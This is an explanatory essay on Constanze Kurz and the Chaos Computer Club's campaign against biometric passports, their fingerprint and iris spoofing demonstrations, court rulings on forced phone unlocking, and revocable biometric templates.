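# Constanze Kurz on biometric identification and the Chaos Computer Club's biometric hacks

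## Who is Constanze Kurz, and why did she oppose biometric passports?

Constanze Kurz is a German computer scientist and author, born in East Berlin in 1974, according to DW's *Talking Germany* (2015). She is a volunteer spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC) and works in the editorial department of netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights. Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Dr. Constanze Kurz* also lists her work as a technical expert for the Federal Constitutional Court in cases on voting computers, data retention and the anti-terror database. She wrote a fortnightly technology column for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung from 2010 to 2019, according to Digital X's *Dr. Constanze Kurz*.

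The CCC is Europe's largest association of hackers, people who take technical systems apart to learn how they work and where they fail. It publishes a magazine, *Die Datenschleuder*, and holds a congress every December.

Biometric identification means recognising people by measurable features of the body, such as a fingerprint, an iris or a face. Kurz and the club have argued against the state's use of it since 2005, and their first large target was Germany's electronic passport, the ePass, introduced on 1 November that year. A radio chip in the cover held the owner's personal data and a digital image of the face, and from 1 November 2007 it also held two fingerprints, according to *Electronic Passport (ePass)* by the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the government's technical authority in the field. An EU regulation of December 2004 required both the facial image and the fingerprints.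 Much of the dispute that followed concerned error rates, which are easy to misread without knowing how the machines reach a decision.

### How a biometric system decides

A person must be enrolled before a biometric system can recognise them. A sensor usually takes several images of a physical feature, and software reduces them to a template, the stored record against which the system compares later measurements. For a fingerprint, the software finds the points where a ridge forks or ends and records their positions. BSI's *Fingerabdruckerkennung* describes this step and notes that poor images yield unreliable points. Some people cannot be enrolled because the software finds too little to measure.

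At a later check, the sensor takes a fresh measurement. No two measurements of one finger are identical, so the software calculates a score *s* for how similar the new measurement is to the template, and somebody has to choose a threshold *t*. The system accepts the person when *s* ≥ *t*. The false rejection rate is the probability that the genuine person scores below *t*, and the false acceptance rate is the probability that somebody else scores *t* or higher. Raising *t* rejects more impostors but also more genuine users, and lowering it does the reverse. Improving both rates together requires a better sensor, image or algorithm, to separate genuine users' scores from impostors' scores more clearly.

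A false rejection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false acceptance rate. BioFinger, an earlier German test, had only 30 participants. Its fingerprint systems wrongly rejected between 1.5 and 30 percent of genuine attempts when set to accept 0.1 percent of impostors, according to the Chaos Computer Club's slides, *Die BioP-II-Studie des BSI*.

Verification compares one person with one template to check whether this is the person named in the document. Identification searches a whole database to find out who somebody is, which creates many more chances for error. If each comparison has a false acceptance rate *p* and the comparisons are independent, a search through *N* templates produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 0.1 percent, a search through a thousand templates produces at least one false match about 63 percent of the time.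 A passport check is verification, the easier task, and the club thought the machines of 2005 were failing even at that.

### The case against the ePass

Chaos Computer Club's *Die Datenschleuder Nr. 87* (2005), a special issue of the club's magazine, sets out the club's objections to biometric passports. Kurz was one of its editors and helped with the layout. Four of the main articles are credited to the pen name "46halbe" and a co-author. The masthead does not connect that name with Kurz or anyone else, so the arguments in those articles can be attributed only to 46halbe and the co-authors. The speaker page Chaos Computer Club's *Constanze Kurz* lists Kurz by name for a session on the government's passport field test at the club's congress in December 2005, when she was a research assistant at Humboldt University in Berlin.

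Otto Schily, the interior minister, had promised that biometric data would make forgery impossible or at least harder. 46halbe and starbug (the security researcher Jan Krissler) replied in the Chaos Computer Club issue that there was hardly any forgery to prevent. The federal police, the passport's manufacturer and the BSI all rated the existing document as highly secure, and a board member of the police union called complete forgeries rare. The two writers also pointed out that an ePass with a dead chip stayed valid. The government confirmed this a month later, adding that border officers would then check the holder by eye as before. A forger who could imitate the printed passport could therefore have used a dead chip, which seriously weakens Schily's argument.

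The chip might still catch a traveller using somebody else's genuine passport. In the same issue, Quintus Dalemicus (another pen name) and 46halbe accepted that a biometric comparison could stop people from lending their passports to lookalikes, and that this might prevent some illegal entries. They denied that it would have prevented the attacks in the United States, Madrid or London, since the attackers were not wanted by the police, had entered legally and could use their own papers. This is a good reply to the claim that the passport was a weapon against terrorism, but a government could still have defended the ePass solely as a way to catch people using borrowed passports.

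46halbe and starbug gave more weight to the loss of control over the data. A German who crosses a border outside the EU hands over a digital face image, and later fingerprints, to officials who are not bound by German law. The traveller cannot find out who stores the data, for what purpose, or whether anyone compares it with a list of suspects. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Sicherheit der biometriegestützten Reisepässe* (2005), its answer to questions from the Left party, the government conceded that the German right to control one's personal data does not apply to processing by other states, and that storage at their borders follows their own law alone. Some officials seem to have worried about the chip too. The club reported in EDRi's *Fingerprints in passports* that the president of the Federal Criminal Police Office kept his passport in a cover that blocked radio waves, and that German diplomats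 were to receive passports without chips.

Germany issued the new passports more than half a year before the EU deadline, even though the security gain seemed small, and the fee rose from 26 to 59 euros. According to the Chaos Computer Club magazine, Gerhard Schabhüser of the BSI explained the early introduction by citing industrial policy. Martin Schallbruch of the interior ministry maintained that security came first, but stressed several times that leadership in biometrics and chip cards would benefit German business. These remarks are good evidence that industrial policy influenced the timetable, but they do not establish the magazine's stronger charge that the fight against terrorism was only a cover.

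The editors predicted that identity cards would become biometric after passports and that a central biometric database would eventually be created. Dalemicus and 46halbe expected surveillance cameras to compare passers-by with stored face images, which could identify demonstrators and so deter others from joining them.

### The field test at Frankfurt Airport

The most detailed article in the issue, by 46halbe and Zapf Dingbatz, dealt with BioP II, the government's own trial of the technology, which the BSI had commissioned from secunet. According to the Chaos Computer Club magazine, 2,081 employees of the airport operator, the border police and Lufthansa enrolled, and they tested one face system, one iris system and two fingerprint systems over two eight-week cycles. The BSI's *BioP I and II* supports this outline, describing more than 2,000 users at four sites in Frankfurt Airport between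 November 2003 and November 2004.

The official summary mostly covered "normal users", defined as people who had used a machine at least 30 times. 46halbe and Dingbatz reasonably objected that few travellers cross an external border that often, and looked at the participants with less practice. The face and fingerprint systems wrongly rejected between 4 and 10 percent of this group, and the iris system wrongly rejected more than 20 percent. More than 50 people could never get the iris system to work.

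The two writers then listed choices that had made even these results look better than they were:

- The testers left out the first seven days of one cycle and the first five of the other, when rejections were most frequent.
- They enrolled up to 5 percent of the participants a second time, citing system errors.
- Midway through the trial they lowered the acceptance threshold of the face system from 0.7 to 0.5.
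- They mostly compared people with the manufacturers' own templates, although the passport would hold a standardised image that every country's machines could read.
- Because 5 to 7 percent of participants presented the wrong finger and 23 percent the wrong eye, they let the fingerprint and iris systems compare each measurement with two stored features instead of one.

The last change helps the forgetful user, but it also gives an impostor two chances, which roughly doubles the false acceptance rate when that rate is small. The BSI's own findings support the point about templates. It had concluded from BioP I, its smaller face recognition trial of 2003, that templates gave the best results but standardised images were more realistic for international use.

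The sample also made the tested systems look more accurate than they would be for the general population. Only about 1 percent of participants were 60 or older, compared with 30 percent of the population by the magazine's count, and older people's features are harder to capture. About 70 percent were men, whom the systems recognised better than women. However, false rejections fell in every group of users over the weeks, so some errors came from people still learning where to stand or how to place a finger.

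Resistance to copies counted for 4 percent of each system's overall score. Both fingerprint systems and the face system received a grade meaning that an attacker with access to the genuine feature could fool them with moderate effort. The testers had switched off the face system's liveness detection, which distinguishes a living body from a copy, because it would have caused the system to reject too many genuine users. Club members had already copied fingerprints with household materials.

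### Do the club's figures hold?

The government's reply does not contradict the central rejection rates. The Deutscher Bundestag document confirms a rate of 23 percent for infrequent users of the iris system, and the government did not object there to the lower rates for faces and fingerprints. It did object to critics' use of the 23 percent figure, because the German passport contains no iris data. That is a fair correction to the Chaos Computer Club's press release *CCC warns of disaster with biometry in new passports*, in which the club gave a range of 3 to 23 percent for the tested systems and immediately imagined tens of thousands of travellers a day stranded in front of red-blinking monitors.

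In the same release, the club claimed that more than half of the participants had dropped out after registration, which looks wrong. Its magazine put the number at about 400 of 2,081, and the slides for the congress talk list 1,633 remaining participants, a loss of 22 percent. The magazine also mentions fewer than 700 "regularly active" participants, so the club may have counted people who used the machines only occasionally as dropouts.

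The figures for BioP I are harder to reconcile. 46halbe and starbug reported that its face recognition systems had wrongly rejected 24 and 52 percent of people, whereas the Chaos Computer Club slides put the rate between 0.5 and 4 percent. The higher rates came with very low false acceptance rates, 0.002 and 0.005 percent, and the slides give no false acceptance rate for the lower ones. A much stricter threshold could account for some or all of the gap. The BSI's own conclusion that face recognition could perform well in controlled light fits the lower figures better. The claim "every second person rejected" is misleading without the threshold.

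In the magazine's best-known figure, 46halbe and Dingbatz calculated that face recognition would wrongly reject more than 5 million people if the test results were applied to all potential passport holders. Germany had about 82 million inhabitants, so 5 million corresponds to a rejection rate of about 6 percent, well inside the reported range. (At 4 percent the result would be 3.3 million, at 10 percent 8.2 million.) The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every resident, infants included, is checked exactly once by a machine from 2004. It doesn't predict how many people would be rejected in a year of real border traffic, since many people never leave the EU and others travel every month. A rejection meant a closer look by an officer, which is a nuisance and perhaps a humiliation, but not a refusal of entry.

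The cost estimate in the Chaos Computer Club issue was, if anything, cautious. The writers assumed four sets of equipment in each of 6,000 registration offices and 15 at each of 419 border posts, at 5,000 euros a set. That comes to 151 million euros, which they reported as "at least 150 million". The government put the price of a single border reader higher, at about 6,500 euros.

### Replies from the government, the laboratories and the courts

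The government mainly answered that BioP II described particular products as they were at the beginning of 2004, and that the tests had confirmed that biometric systems were suitable in principle. It added in the Deutscher Bundestag document that no recognition system was yet in use with the ePass. This answered the concern about stranded travellers for the time being, but it also meant that Germans were paying for a feature their border police could not use. 46halbe and starbug had expected this, writing that the passports would not be usable for biometric checks in the foreseeable future.

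The club also complained that lawmakers had ignored the study. Secunet, however, says in the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report* that Germany chose the features for its passport on the basis of the results. The club's account fits the dates better, because the EU chose the face and fingerprints in December 2004, a month after the field test ended and most of a year before the BSI published the study. Officials may well have known interim results by then, but parliament and the public did not.

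Later tests support the government on accuracy and weaken the claim that the technology does not work. Dermalog, which supplied one of the two fingerprint systems in BioP II, has since taken part in one-to-one tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Biometric Update's *0 false negative for Dermalog in NIST FRIF identification flats evaluation* gives its rate of missed matches as "0.0040 percent" at a false match rate of 0.0001. The second number is evidently a share (one in ten thousand), and the first probably is too, which would make it 0.4 percent. Even at 0.4 percent, the magazine's calculation for 82 million people would yield about 330,000 rejections instead of 5 million. For faces, the leading algorithms in NIST's one-to-one tests miss well under 1 percent of genuine pairs of visa photographs, at a false match rate of one in a million. Error rates at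 a real border will be higher, because these tests run software on stored images and leave out mistakes such as a traveller offering the wrong finger.

In 2005, both sides acknowledged that too little was known about ageing. A German passport is valid for ten years, and the BSI admitted that it did not know enough about how changes in a face or finger affect recognition. In *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, a joint project of the BSI and a university near Bonn, Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) followed more than 400 people for two and a half years. The participants' face comparison scores varied more from one day to another than over the whole period. This is reassuring, but the study covered only a quarter of the time a passport is valid.

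Michael Schwarz, who had refused to give his fingerprints for a passport and whose lawsuit the club supported, lost before the EU Court of Justice in October 2013, as *Requiring fingerprints in EU passports legal* (2013) reported. The court agreed that taking fingerprints interferes with the rights to private life and data protection, but held that the fight against forgery and fraudulent use justified it. The judges also reasoned that a method need not be wholly reliable if it makes the acceptance of unauthorised people much less likely, and that a traveller whom the machine wrongly rejects faces a more thorough check instead of automatic refusal. This answers much of the magazine's case about false rejections, but doesn't help Germans whose data a foreign state has stored.

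### Which predictions came true

The prediction about identity cards came true. Since August 2021 Germany has issued them only with fingerprints (netzpolitik.org, *Biometrische Daten*). Digitalcourage (2020), a German digital rights group, had called the requirement disproportionate and advised people to apply for a card before the deadline. Another German challenge reached the EU Court of Justice as case C-61/22, and in March 2024 the judges ruled that requiring fingerprints was compatible with fundamental rights. But they declared the regulation invalid because the EU had adopted it under the wrong treaty article, using a procedure that did not require unanimity among the member states. To avoid a gap, they left it in force until the end of 2026 at the latest. In June 2025 the member states adopted a replacement that keeps the fingerprint requirement.

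Predicting that fingerprints would be added to passports in 2007 deserves less credit, because the EU regulation already provided for it. German police did start searching by face, though they first used their own photo collections rather than passport images.

Germany has not created a central database in the form the editors feared. The German Passport Act forbids a nationwide database of passport biometrics, and passport offices must delete the fingerprints once they have handed over the document, but the local offices keep the photographs. Dalemicus and 46halbe had warned in the Chaos Computer Club issue that scattered registers with a common search function would amount to much the same thing as a central file. Since 2017, German law has allowed the police and the intelligence services to retrieve passport photographs from those registers automatically. They can call up the picture of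 a person whose name they already have, but this does not let them search the registers for an unknown face.

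## How did the Chaos Computer Club fool fingerprint and iris sensors?

The objections to the ePass in 2005 relied largely on statistics from the government's own tests. From 2008 the club became better known for video demonstrations that anyone could follow, in which its members copied fingerprints and irises and held the copies up to working sensors. Specialists use the term spoofing for getting a sensor to accept an artificial copy of a body feature as genuine. Jan Krissler (starbug) did most of the technical work.

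### Why a sensor accepts a copy

A sensor measures a pattern and perhaps a few physical properties of whatever is in front of it. Optical fingerprint sensors photograph the ridges. Capacitive sensors, the type in Apple's phones, register small electrical differences between the ridges, which touch the surface, and the valleys, which don't. A copy that has the same relief and affects the sensor roughly as skin does will produce nearly the same data as the finger. An iris scanner photographs the coloured ring around the pupil, usually in infrared light, so a sufficiently detailed picture may fool it.

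A low false acceptance rate offers no protection against copied fingerprints, because it counts only strangers who present their own fingers. A system that accepts one stranger in 50,000 could still accept a good copy nearly every time. A stricter threshold would force the attacker to make a sharper copy. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, said in The Register's *Get your German interior minister's fingerprint here* (2008) that designers tend to prefer wrong acceptances to wrong rejections, and that few scanners had any way to prevent spoofing.

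### Wolfgang Schäuble's fingerprint, 2008

Schäuble was the interior minister when Germany began storing fingerprints in passports, and he had promised that the technology would keep the authorities a step ahead of criminals. In the summer of 2007 he drank from a water glass during a public discussion at Humboldt University in Berlin, and a sympathiser of the club obtained a fingerprint from the glass. Krissler, who prepared the print for publication, believed it came from the right index finger because Schäuble was right-handed.

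In March 2008 the club printed Interior Minister Wolfgang Schäuble's fingerprint in more than 4,000 copies of its magazine, once in ink and once on a thin film that readers could wear on a fingertip. Chaos Computer Club's *die datenschleuder* (2008) presented the film as the first entry in a "biometric album", with empty spaces for Chancellor Angela Merkel, the president of the Federal Criminal Police Office and Schäuble's predecessor Otto Schily, among others.

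Nobody in the club had been able to test whether a reader would accept the film as Schäuble's finger. But Krissler had stored his own fingerprints on the same film and fooled about 20 readers with it, according to Karsten Nohl, a colleague who translated for him. Nohl told The Register that these included the model used in German passport offices, which customs officials were also starting to use at the border. His success is good evidence that the readers could not distinguish film from skin. It doesn't show whether the print from the glass was complete and sharp enough to match Schäuble's finger, because Krissler could capture his own prints under much better conditions.

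The film alone would not have got anyone through a border as Schäuble. Border readers compare the finger with the print stored on the passport's chip, so an impostor would also have needed the minister's passport and an officer who noticed neither the different face nor the film. Passport offices were more vulnerable because their readers record the print used in later checks. An applicant wearing someone else's print might have had it stored in a passport with his own photograph.

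Schäuble told Die Zeit, "My fingerprint is no secret," and added that anyone could have it, The Local reported. His ministry saw no connection between the stunt and the ePass and did not want to join an "almost philosophical debate". But Schäuble had conceded the club's main premise. If anyone can have the fingerprint, the security of a check depends entirely on whether the reader, or a person watching it, can tell a finger from a copy. Schneier (2008), in *German Minister's Fingerprint Published*, called the publication a good demonstration that a fingerprint is not a secret, and a great political hack.

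Club spokesman Dirk Engling wanted the use of fingerprints to identify citizens to end as soon as possible. Frank Rieger, another spokesman, said in EDRi's *Fingerprinting the fingerprint proponent* (2008) that biometric fingerprints offered no security and only increased surveillance. Rieger's claim went further than the club's writers had in 2005, when they conceded that biometrics could catch borrowed passports. Spoofing weakens that benefit, but a traveller without a copy of the owner's fingerprint would still fail the check.

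Kurz helped with the publication but did not speak for it publicly. The masthead lists 46halbe, starbug and erdgeist (Engling) as chief editors, and an article on data retention in the same issue gives Kurz's name with an e-mail address beginning "46halbe". The 46halbe who co-wrote the passport articles of 2005 was therefore very probably Kurz, which would mean she helped write the club's main arguments against the ePass. In DW's *Germany's Nice Hackers* (2008), published three months after the fingerprint, she spoke as the club's spokeswoman about how its role had changed since the 1980s, when associates sold stolen data to the KGB. The club's announcements of the three later demonstrations quote Krissler, Rieger and Engling, but not Kurz. The 2014 and 2017 announcements were posted under the name 46halbe, which shows at most that she posted them.

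### Apple's Touch ID, 2013

The iPhone 5s went on sale in September 2013 with a fingerprint sensor, Touch ID, that Apple advertised as "highly secure". Less than 48 hours later, the Chaos Computer Club (2013) announced that Krissler had unlocked one with a copy of its user's fingerprint. Unlike the Schäuble film, this was a complete test, from a print left on a surface to an unlocked phone. Schneier (2013) noted in a later addition to his post, *Apple's iPhone Fingerprint Reader Successfully Hacked*, that the print came from the phone itself. In DW's *Fingerprint gimmick* (2013), Engling compared this to sticking a note with the PIN to the back of the phone.

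Krissler said Apple's sensor differed from earlier ones mainly in its higher resolution, so he only had to make a finer copy. But in an update to its announcement, the club called the method it had first described "somewhat unreliable", because the ridges on the copy were too shallow. Krissler had to use a different process, based on the same principle, to make a copy with deeper ridges and a better electrical response.

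A copy's reliability matters because an iPhone asks for the passcode after five failed attempts. If a copy works with probability *q* each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − *q*)^5. A copy that works one time in five would then open the phone about 67 percent of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a copy with a serious flaw will probably fail all five times. The attacker may also have no second print to work from.

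People disagreed about how hard the attack was. Krissler called it trivial, but according to 9to5Mac's *Video reveals how the Touch ID hack was performed*, he took nearly 30 hours from opening the box to achieving a reliable bypass. He estimated that with better preparation it would have taken half an hour. Marc Rogers of the security firm Lookout, who had found his own way past Touch ID, thought it was anything but easy, and said in remarks carried by MacSurfer that it took a mixture of skills, knowledge of academic research and the patience of a crime scene technician. The two accounts are compatible because Krissler had been copying fingerprints for years, and a method that is simple for someone with his experience can still be too hard for most thieves.

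### Ursula von der Leyen's thumbprint, 2014

The first two copies required an object that the target had touched. At the club's congress in December 2014, Krissler showed that photographs might be enough. He used pictures of the hand of Ursula von der Leyen, then the defence minister, taken at a press conference that October. The Register's *German minister photo fingerprint 'theft' seemed far too EASY, wail securobods* (2014) mentions a telephoto lens, while Chaos Computer Club's *Fingerprint Biometrics hacked again* (2014) describes a standard camera at public events. No single photograph showed the whole thumb clearly, so he used several from different angles and produced an image of the print with VeriFinger, a commercial fingerprint program.

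This demonstration proved less than its fame suggests. None of the reports describes a test on a device that had von der Leyen's thumb enrolled, and the club claimed only that such prints "could be used" for authentication. Silicon UK noted at the time that it was not known whether Krissler had produced an exact replica. Without a genuine print for comparison, nobody could say how many ridge endings and forks he had got right. DW's *Hackers have minister's fingerprint* (2014) reports that he showed a fake fingerprint fooling an iPhone in the same talk, which showed again that copies can pass but not that a copy made from this image would have.

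The talk undermined the idea that people could protect their fingerprints by being careful with drinking glasses. After the Schäuble affair, the club had claimed with some pride that leading politicians now watched what they touched in public. Krissler joked that they would presumably have to wear gloves as well.

### The Samsung Galaxy S8, 2017

In May 2017 the Chaos Computer Club (2017) again ran a full test on a real device, this time the iris scanner of Samsung's Galaxy S8. Members unlocked the phone by photographing its registered user's eye in infrared light, printing the picture and placing a contact lens on top.

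The scanner evidently checked for an iris pattern and a curved surface, and the dummy eye supplied both. The fine structure of dark irises is much easier to see in infrared light, which ordinary cameras filter out. A camera without that filter records the same detail as the phone. The contact lens imitates the curvature of a real eye, which a flat sheet of paper lacks.

The club also wrote that a good camera could take a suitable picture from up to five metres away. That figure comes from Krissler's 2014 talk, not from the S8 test, which used a photograph taken at medium distance. Engling argued that irises carry an even greater risk than fingerprints because people expose them constantly, and that a high-resolution picture from the internet would sometimes be enough. The video does not demonstrate an attack using a picture from the internet.

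According to Silicon UK's *Samsung Galaxy S8 Iris Scanner Tricked By Chaos Computer Club Hacker Group*, Samsung said it was aware of the issue and had developed the scanner through rigorous testing to prevent attempts to get past it with, for example, images of a person's iris. It promised to respond quickly to any potential vulnerability. The club had used an image of an iris with a lens added, so Samsung was repeating a claim that the video had just refuted. Apple's "highly secure" is too vague to refute as clearly, but it is hard to reconcile with a lock that could be opened with a fingerprint taken from the phone's own casing.

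### Is a lock that can be fooled worth having?

Rieger concluded from the Touch ID test that it was stupid to secure anything with a feature that people cannot change and leave everywhere. He called biometrics a technology of oppression and control, unsuited to everyday devices. Schneier liked the hack but disagreed with Rieger's conclusion. He wrote that Apple was balancing security against convenience and offering a replacement for a four-digit PIN that many owners never bothered to set. He considered the fingerprint a good trade-off for a lot of people.

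Schneier had the better argument about the phones of 2013. The club had shown that a skilled person with the phone, a usable print and a few hours could get in. But it had not compared fingerprint locks with the alternatives people used, and even a flawed lock is an improvement for an owner who would otherwise have had none. The demonstrations also don't show that attacks on many people at once are practical. An attacker needs a separate fingerprint copy and physical possession of the phone for each victim. Even at Krissler's optimistic half an hour each, a thousand phones would take 500 hours, which most thieves could put to better use by selling the phones.

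PINs can also be stolen. Silicon UK pointed out that a thief could probably watch somebody type a PIN more easily than build a dummy eye, and DW's report on the 2014 congress mentions a method of reading PINs from reflections in the pupils of people taking selfies. Engling's 2017 advice to use a PIN instead of a body feature is therefore safest for people who choose a long code and shield it.

One of Schneier's arguments for Touch ID, that a phone was not a device for withdrawing money from a bank, is weaker now. By 2017 Samsung had announced that its iris scanner would authorise payments, and people now use a finger or face to approve purchases and sign in without a password. Attackers therefore have more reason to spend half an hour on a single target. The people most exposed are those whose attacker knows them, such as a jealous partner or a colleague with access to their desk. The club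 came close to saying this in 2017, when it conceded that iris recognition might be "barely sufficient" against complete strangers.

### When the finger is genuine

In its 2013 announcement, the club also warned that police can press an arrested person's finger onto a sensor, whereas forcing someone to reveal a long passcode is much harder in most jurisdictions. Liveness detection does not prevent this, because the finger is alive and belongs to the right person.

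Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed on 13 March 2025 that investigators may force a suspect's finger onto a phone's sensor to unlock it. The case concerned a man suspected of breaking a ban on working with children. A judge had ordered a search of his home, mainly to find mobile phones. When he refused to unlock the ones they found, officers forced his right index finger onto the sensor. The phones contained incriminating images, and he argued that the courts could not use them as evidence.

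The judges based the forced unlocking on section 81b of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which allows the police to take a suspect's photograph and fingerprints and to carry out "similar measures". They based access to the data on the separate rules for seizing evidence. They also required a court to review the intrusion in advance, and found that the search order met this condition because it was aimed at phones and their contents. They found no violation of the man's right not to incriminate himself, because that right protects suspects from having to take an active part in their own conviction, but they must tolerate measures carried out on their bodies. The right does cover a PIN, since a suspect would have to disclose it.

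Many German legal scholars object that section 81b exists to establish who somebody is, and that using a person's finger to unlock their private data is a different kind of act. They also doubt that the ruling satisfies the EU Court of Justice, which wants legislators to define the types of offence that justify access to a phone. The German judges added that the evidence would have been admissible even if the unlocking had no legal basis. If the scholars are right, this leaves suspects with little protection in practice.

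The ruling supports the club's warning more strongly than any of the copies supports its broader claims. Officers need a judge's approval before unlocking an arrested person's phone, but a suspect with only a passcode is now clearly better protected than one who also uses a fingerprint. Commentators expect the same reasoning to cover face recognition. A phone that has been switched off requires the passcode first, so its owner is better protected until the passcode is entered.

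### Liveness detection and current phones

The phones in the club's tests are old, and Samsung dropped the iris scanner from its flagship models in 2019. Many newer phones unlock by face. In *Ist Biometrie sicher?*, a user guide from June 2026, Selinger explains that such a phone compares a three-dimensional scan and further measurements with the stored record. That should defeat a flat photograph, which Krissler used against face recognition software in 2014, but it does not by itself defeat a well-made mask. Neither Selinger's description of the scanner nor the club's results from 2013 and 2017 can show how often a good copy would fool a phone sold in 2026.

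Such a test has to count accepted copies separately from accepted strangers, and its result applies only to the types and materials of copy that the testers tried. If a phone rejects one kind of mask in all of 150 independent attempts, the mask's true success rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Manufacturers must also keep the check lenient enough to accept genuine users, a problem the BioP II testers had with their face system.

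The industry took the problem seriously after Touch ID. The Biometrics Institute, an international association of biometrics users and suppliers, campaigned for widespread use of spoof detection, according to Biometric Update's *German researcher reverse-engineers a fingerprint using photos*. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Gizmodo's *Hackers Reproduce A German Politician's Fingerprint From Photos*, said that forging a static feature such as a fingerprint was "not trivial" but possible, and that people were turning to features that are "alive", such as the veins in a finger or the way a person walks.

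Veins have one advantage over fingerprints, because people don't leave their vein patterns on objects they touch. But at a later congress in Leipzig, researchers fooled a hand-vein reader with an inexpensive fake, as Biometric Update reported. A vein pattern is as static as a fingerprint, and a reader that checks only the pattern cannot detect whether blood is flowing.

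## Can a leaked fingerprint, iris or face be replaced?

The club's copies of fingers and eyes also support a broader argument about what happens after a leak. When somebody steals a password, its owner picks a new one and the stolen one becomes worthless. Security specialists call this revocation: making a compromised credential useless and issuing a new one. According to the club, people cannot do this with their bodies. Its argument has four premises:

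- People expose their fingerprints, irises and faces every day.
- A copy of a feature can pass as the original.
- Nobody can exchange a finger the way they exchange a password.
- Many systems rely on the same feature.

If all these premises hold, one leak does lasting harm in every system that uses the biometric feature. The sensor demonstrations support the premises about exposure and copying, at least for the devices tested. How far the other premises hold depends on what leaked and who stored it.

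### Where the argument comes from

Krissler made part of this argument before Germany issued its first ePass. His slides for the club's congress, *Biometrie in Technik und Politik* (starbug, 2004), compare three ways of proving who one is: something one has, such as a smart card, something one knows, such as a password, and something one is. People can exchange a card or change a password, but his table lists body features as changeable only to a limited degree. This is right, because most people can switch to another finger or the other iris, but they have only one face. For whether a person can pass a body feature on to somebody else, he wrote "no" with a question mark, which was reasonable given that he had made fake fingers himself.

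His 2005 version of the argument was stronger. In *Biometrie*, his slides for a talk at the Datenspuren conference (starbug, 2005), he wrote that a person's raw biometric data, meaning the sensor's images rather than templates, stay tied to that person for life and cannot be exchanged. He also proposed remedies, which the later slogans mostly left out. He suggested storing only templates, though he noted that they were not standardised and so would not work across different systems. He also demanded that the state build no central database and that the chip in the document do the comparison itself, so that the template could stay on the card.

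*iPhone Fingerprint Authentication* (Schneier, 2013), written the day before Apple was expected to announce Touch ID, pointed out that biometric features are not keys, because they are not secret. Later that month, in the Chaos Computer Club announcement, Rieger objected to Touch ID because people leave their fingerprints everywhere and cannot change them. His objection applies even if nobody steals a database, since the fingerprints have in effect leaked before any system stores them.

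The claim that a leaked feature is lost for good should be credited to the club, and to Krissler and Rieger by name, because Kurz argued along different lines. In FIfF-Kommunikation (2018), the magazine of a German association of computer scientists, she criticized an EU plan to require fingerprints in identity cards from the age of twelve as unnecessary. The German federal police had found fewer than a hundred complete forgeries in seven years, and the responsible EU commissioner had not explained how everybody's fingerprints would improve security. She also repeated the club's old point about dead chips. None of these objections depends on whether a leaked fingerprint can be replaced.

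In a 2005 article in the Chaos Computer Club's magazine, Dalemicus and 46halbe (very probably Kurz) warned that criminals could lay false trails at a crime scene because people leave fingerprints in so many places. A copied print therefore poses a lasting danger, which changing a login would not remove. The article does not, however, compare fingerprints with passwords.

### What has leaked, and from where

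Three different things can leak: the feature itself, a stored image of it, or a template.

A biometric feature can leak without any computer system failing, as when somebody lifts a fingerprint from a glass or photographs an eye, and no computer system can repair the damage. But the attacker has to get near each victim and may get only a smudged print. Database leaks still matter, even though everybody exposes these features anyway, because a stolen database of images supplies clean pictures of many people at once, usually with their names.

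Krissler needed only an image to start making a copy. A template is a short list of numbers and contains less information than an image, but researchers have reconstructed fingerprint images from the ridge points stored in templates. Some of these images fooled recognition software, so losing an unprotected template is also dangerous.

A phone normally keeps the template on its own chip. If the owner learns that somebody has copied their right index fingerprint, they can delete that finger from the phone and use another one or a passcode. The copy then no longer opens the phone, even though the owner's finger hasn't changed. They have to repeat the deletion on every other device where that finger is enrolled, and somebody who unlocks by face can't switch to a different face.

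The phone's design also limits the harm from using one biometric feature in many places. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) checked 121 digital services in January 2024 and found that 46 percent let customers protect their accounts with biometrics (*Nutzung von Biometrie in der 2FA*, 2024). A service that relies on the phone's own check receives only a cryptographic confirmation, so thieves who break into the service find no fingerprints to steal. Someone who has copied a customer's fingerprint also still needs that customer's phone. A service that collects images or templates on its own servers offers neither protection.

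People whose images are stored in a central database have no comparable remedy. They cannot delete their own enrolment, and a new picture would show the same finger. Even if the authority deletes the images, it cannot recall copies that others have made. According to one expert statement to a Bundestag hearing, deletion does not protect data on the internet because one would have to catch every copy, so the state must avoid making collection possible in the first place. Because of such problems, the computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann recommended in his 2005 slides for TU Dresden that biometrics be used only between people and their own devices.

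Pfitzmann's rule would permit Touch ID, which Rieger rejected, and forbid storing fingerprints in the ePass. It fits the evidence on revocation better than a general rejection of biometrics does. The passport is an intermediate case because its holder carries the chip and a foreign border authority can copy and keep its images.

### A template that can be revoked

Some systems can make even a stored record replaceable. The idea comes from password storage, where a well-designed website keeps only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Hashing a fingerprint directly does not work, because no two readings are identical and one changed bit produces a completely different hash. In 1999, Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg proposed a way around this called fuzzy commitment, which hashes a random secret instead of the fingerprint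 and uses the fingerprint to hide the secret.

The system has to recover the secret despite small errors in the reading, so it encodes the secret with an error-correcting code. In a toy version, it draws two random bits and writes each one three times. The four possible codewords are 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. The system then combines the codeword with the feature by XOR, which gives 0 where two bit strings agree and 1 where they differ. Applying XOR with the same string again restores the original.

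Suppose a finger gives the feature 101100 at enrolment and the system draws the codeword 111000.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 101100 XOR 111000 | 010100, stored with a hash of 111000 |
| Later reading | 100100 XOR 010100 | 110000, corrected to 111000 |
| New record after a leak | 101100 XOR 000111 | 101011, stored with a hash of 000111 |
| Old record compared with new | 010100 XOR 101011 | 111111 |

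In the later reading, the sensor gets the third bit wrong, so the XOR yields the codeword with the same error. Majority voting within each group of three bits turns 110 back into 111. The system hashes the corrected codeword and accepts the finger because the result matches the stored hash. Two errors in the same group would have produced a different codeword and a false rejection. The code therefore replaces the threshold used in an ordinary system, with the same trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections.

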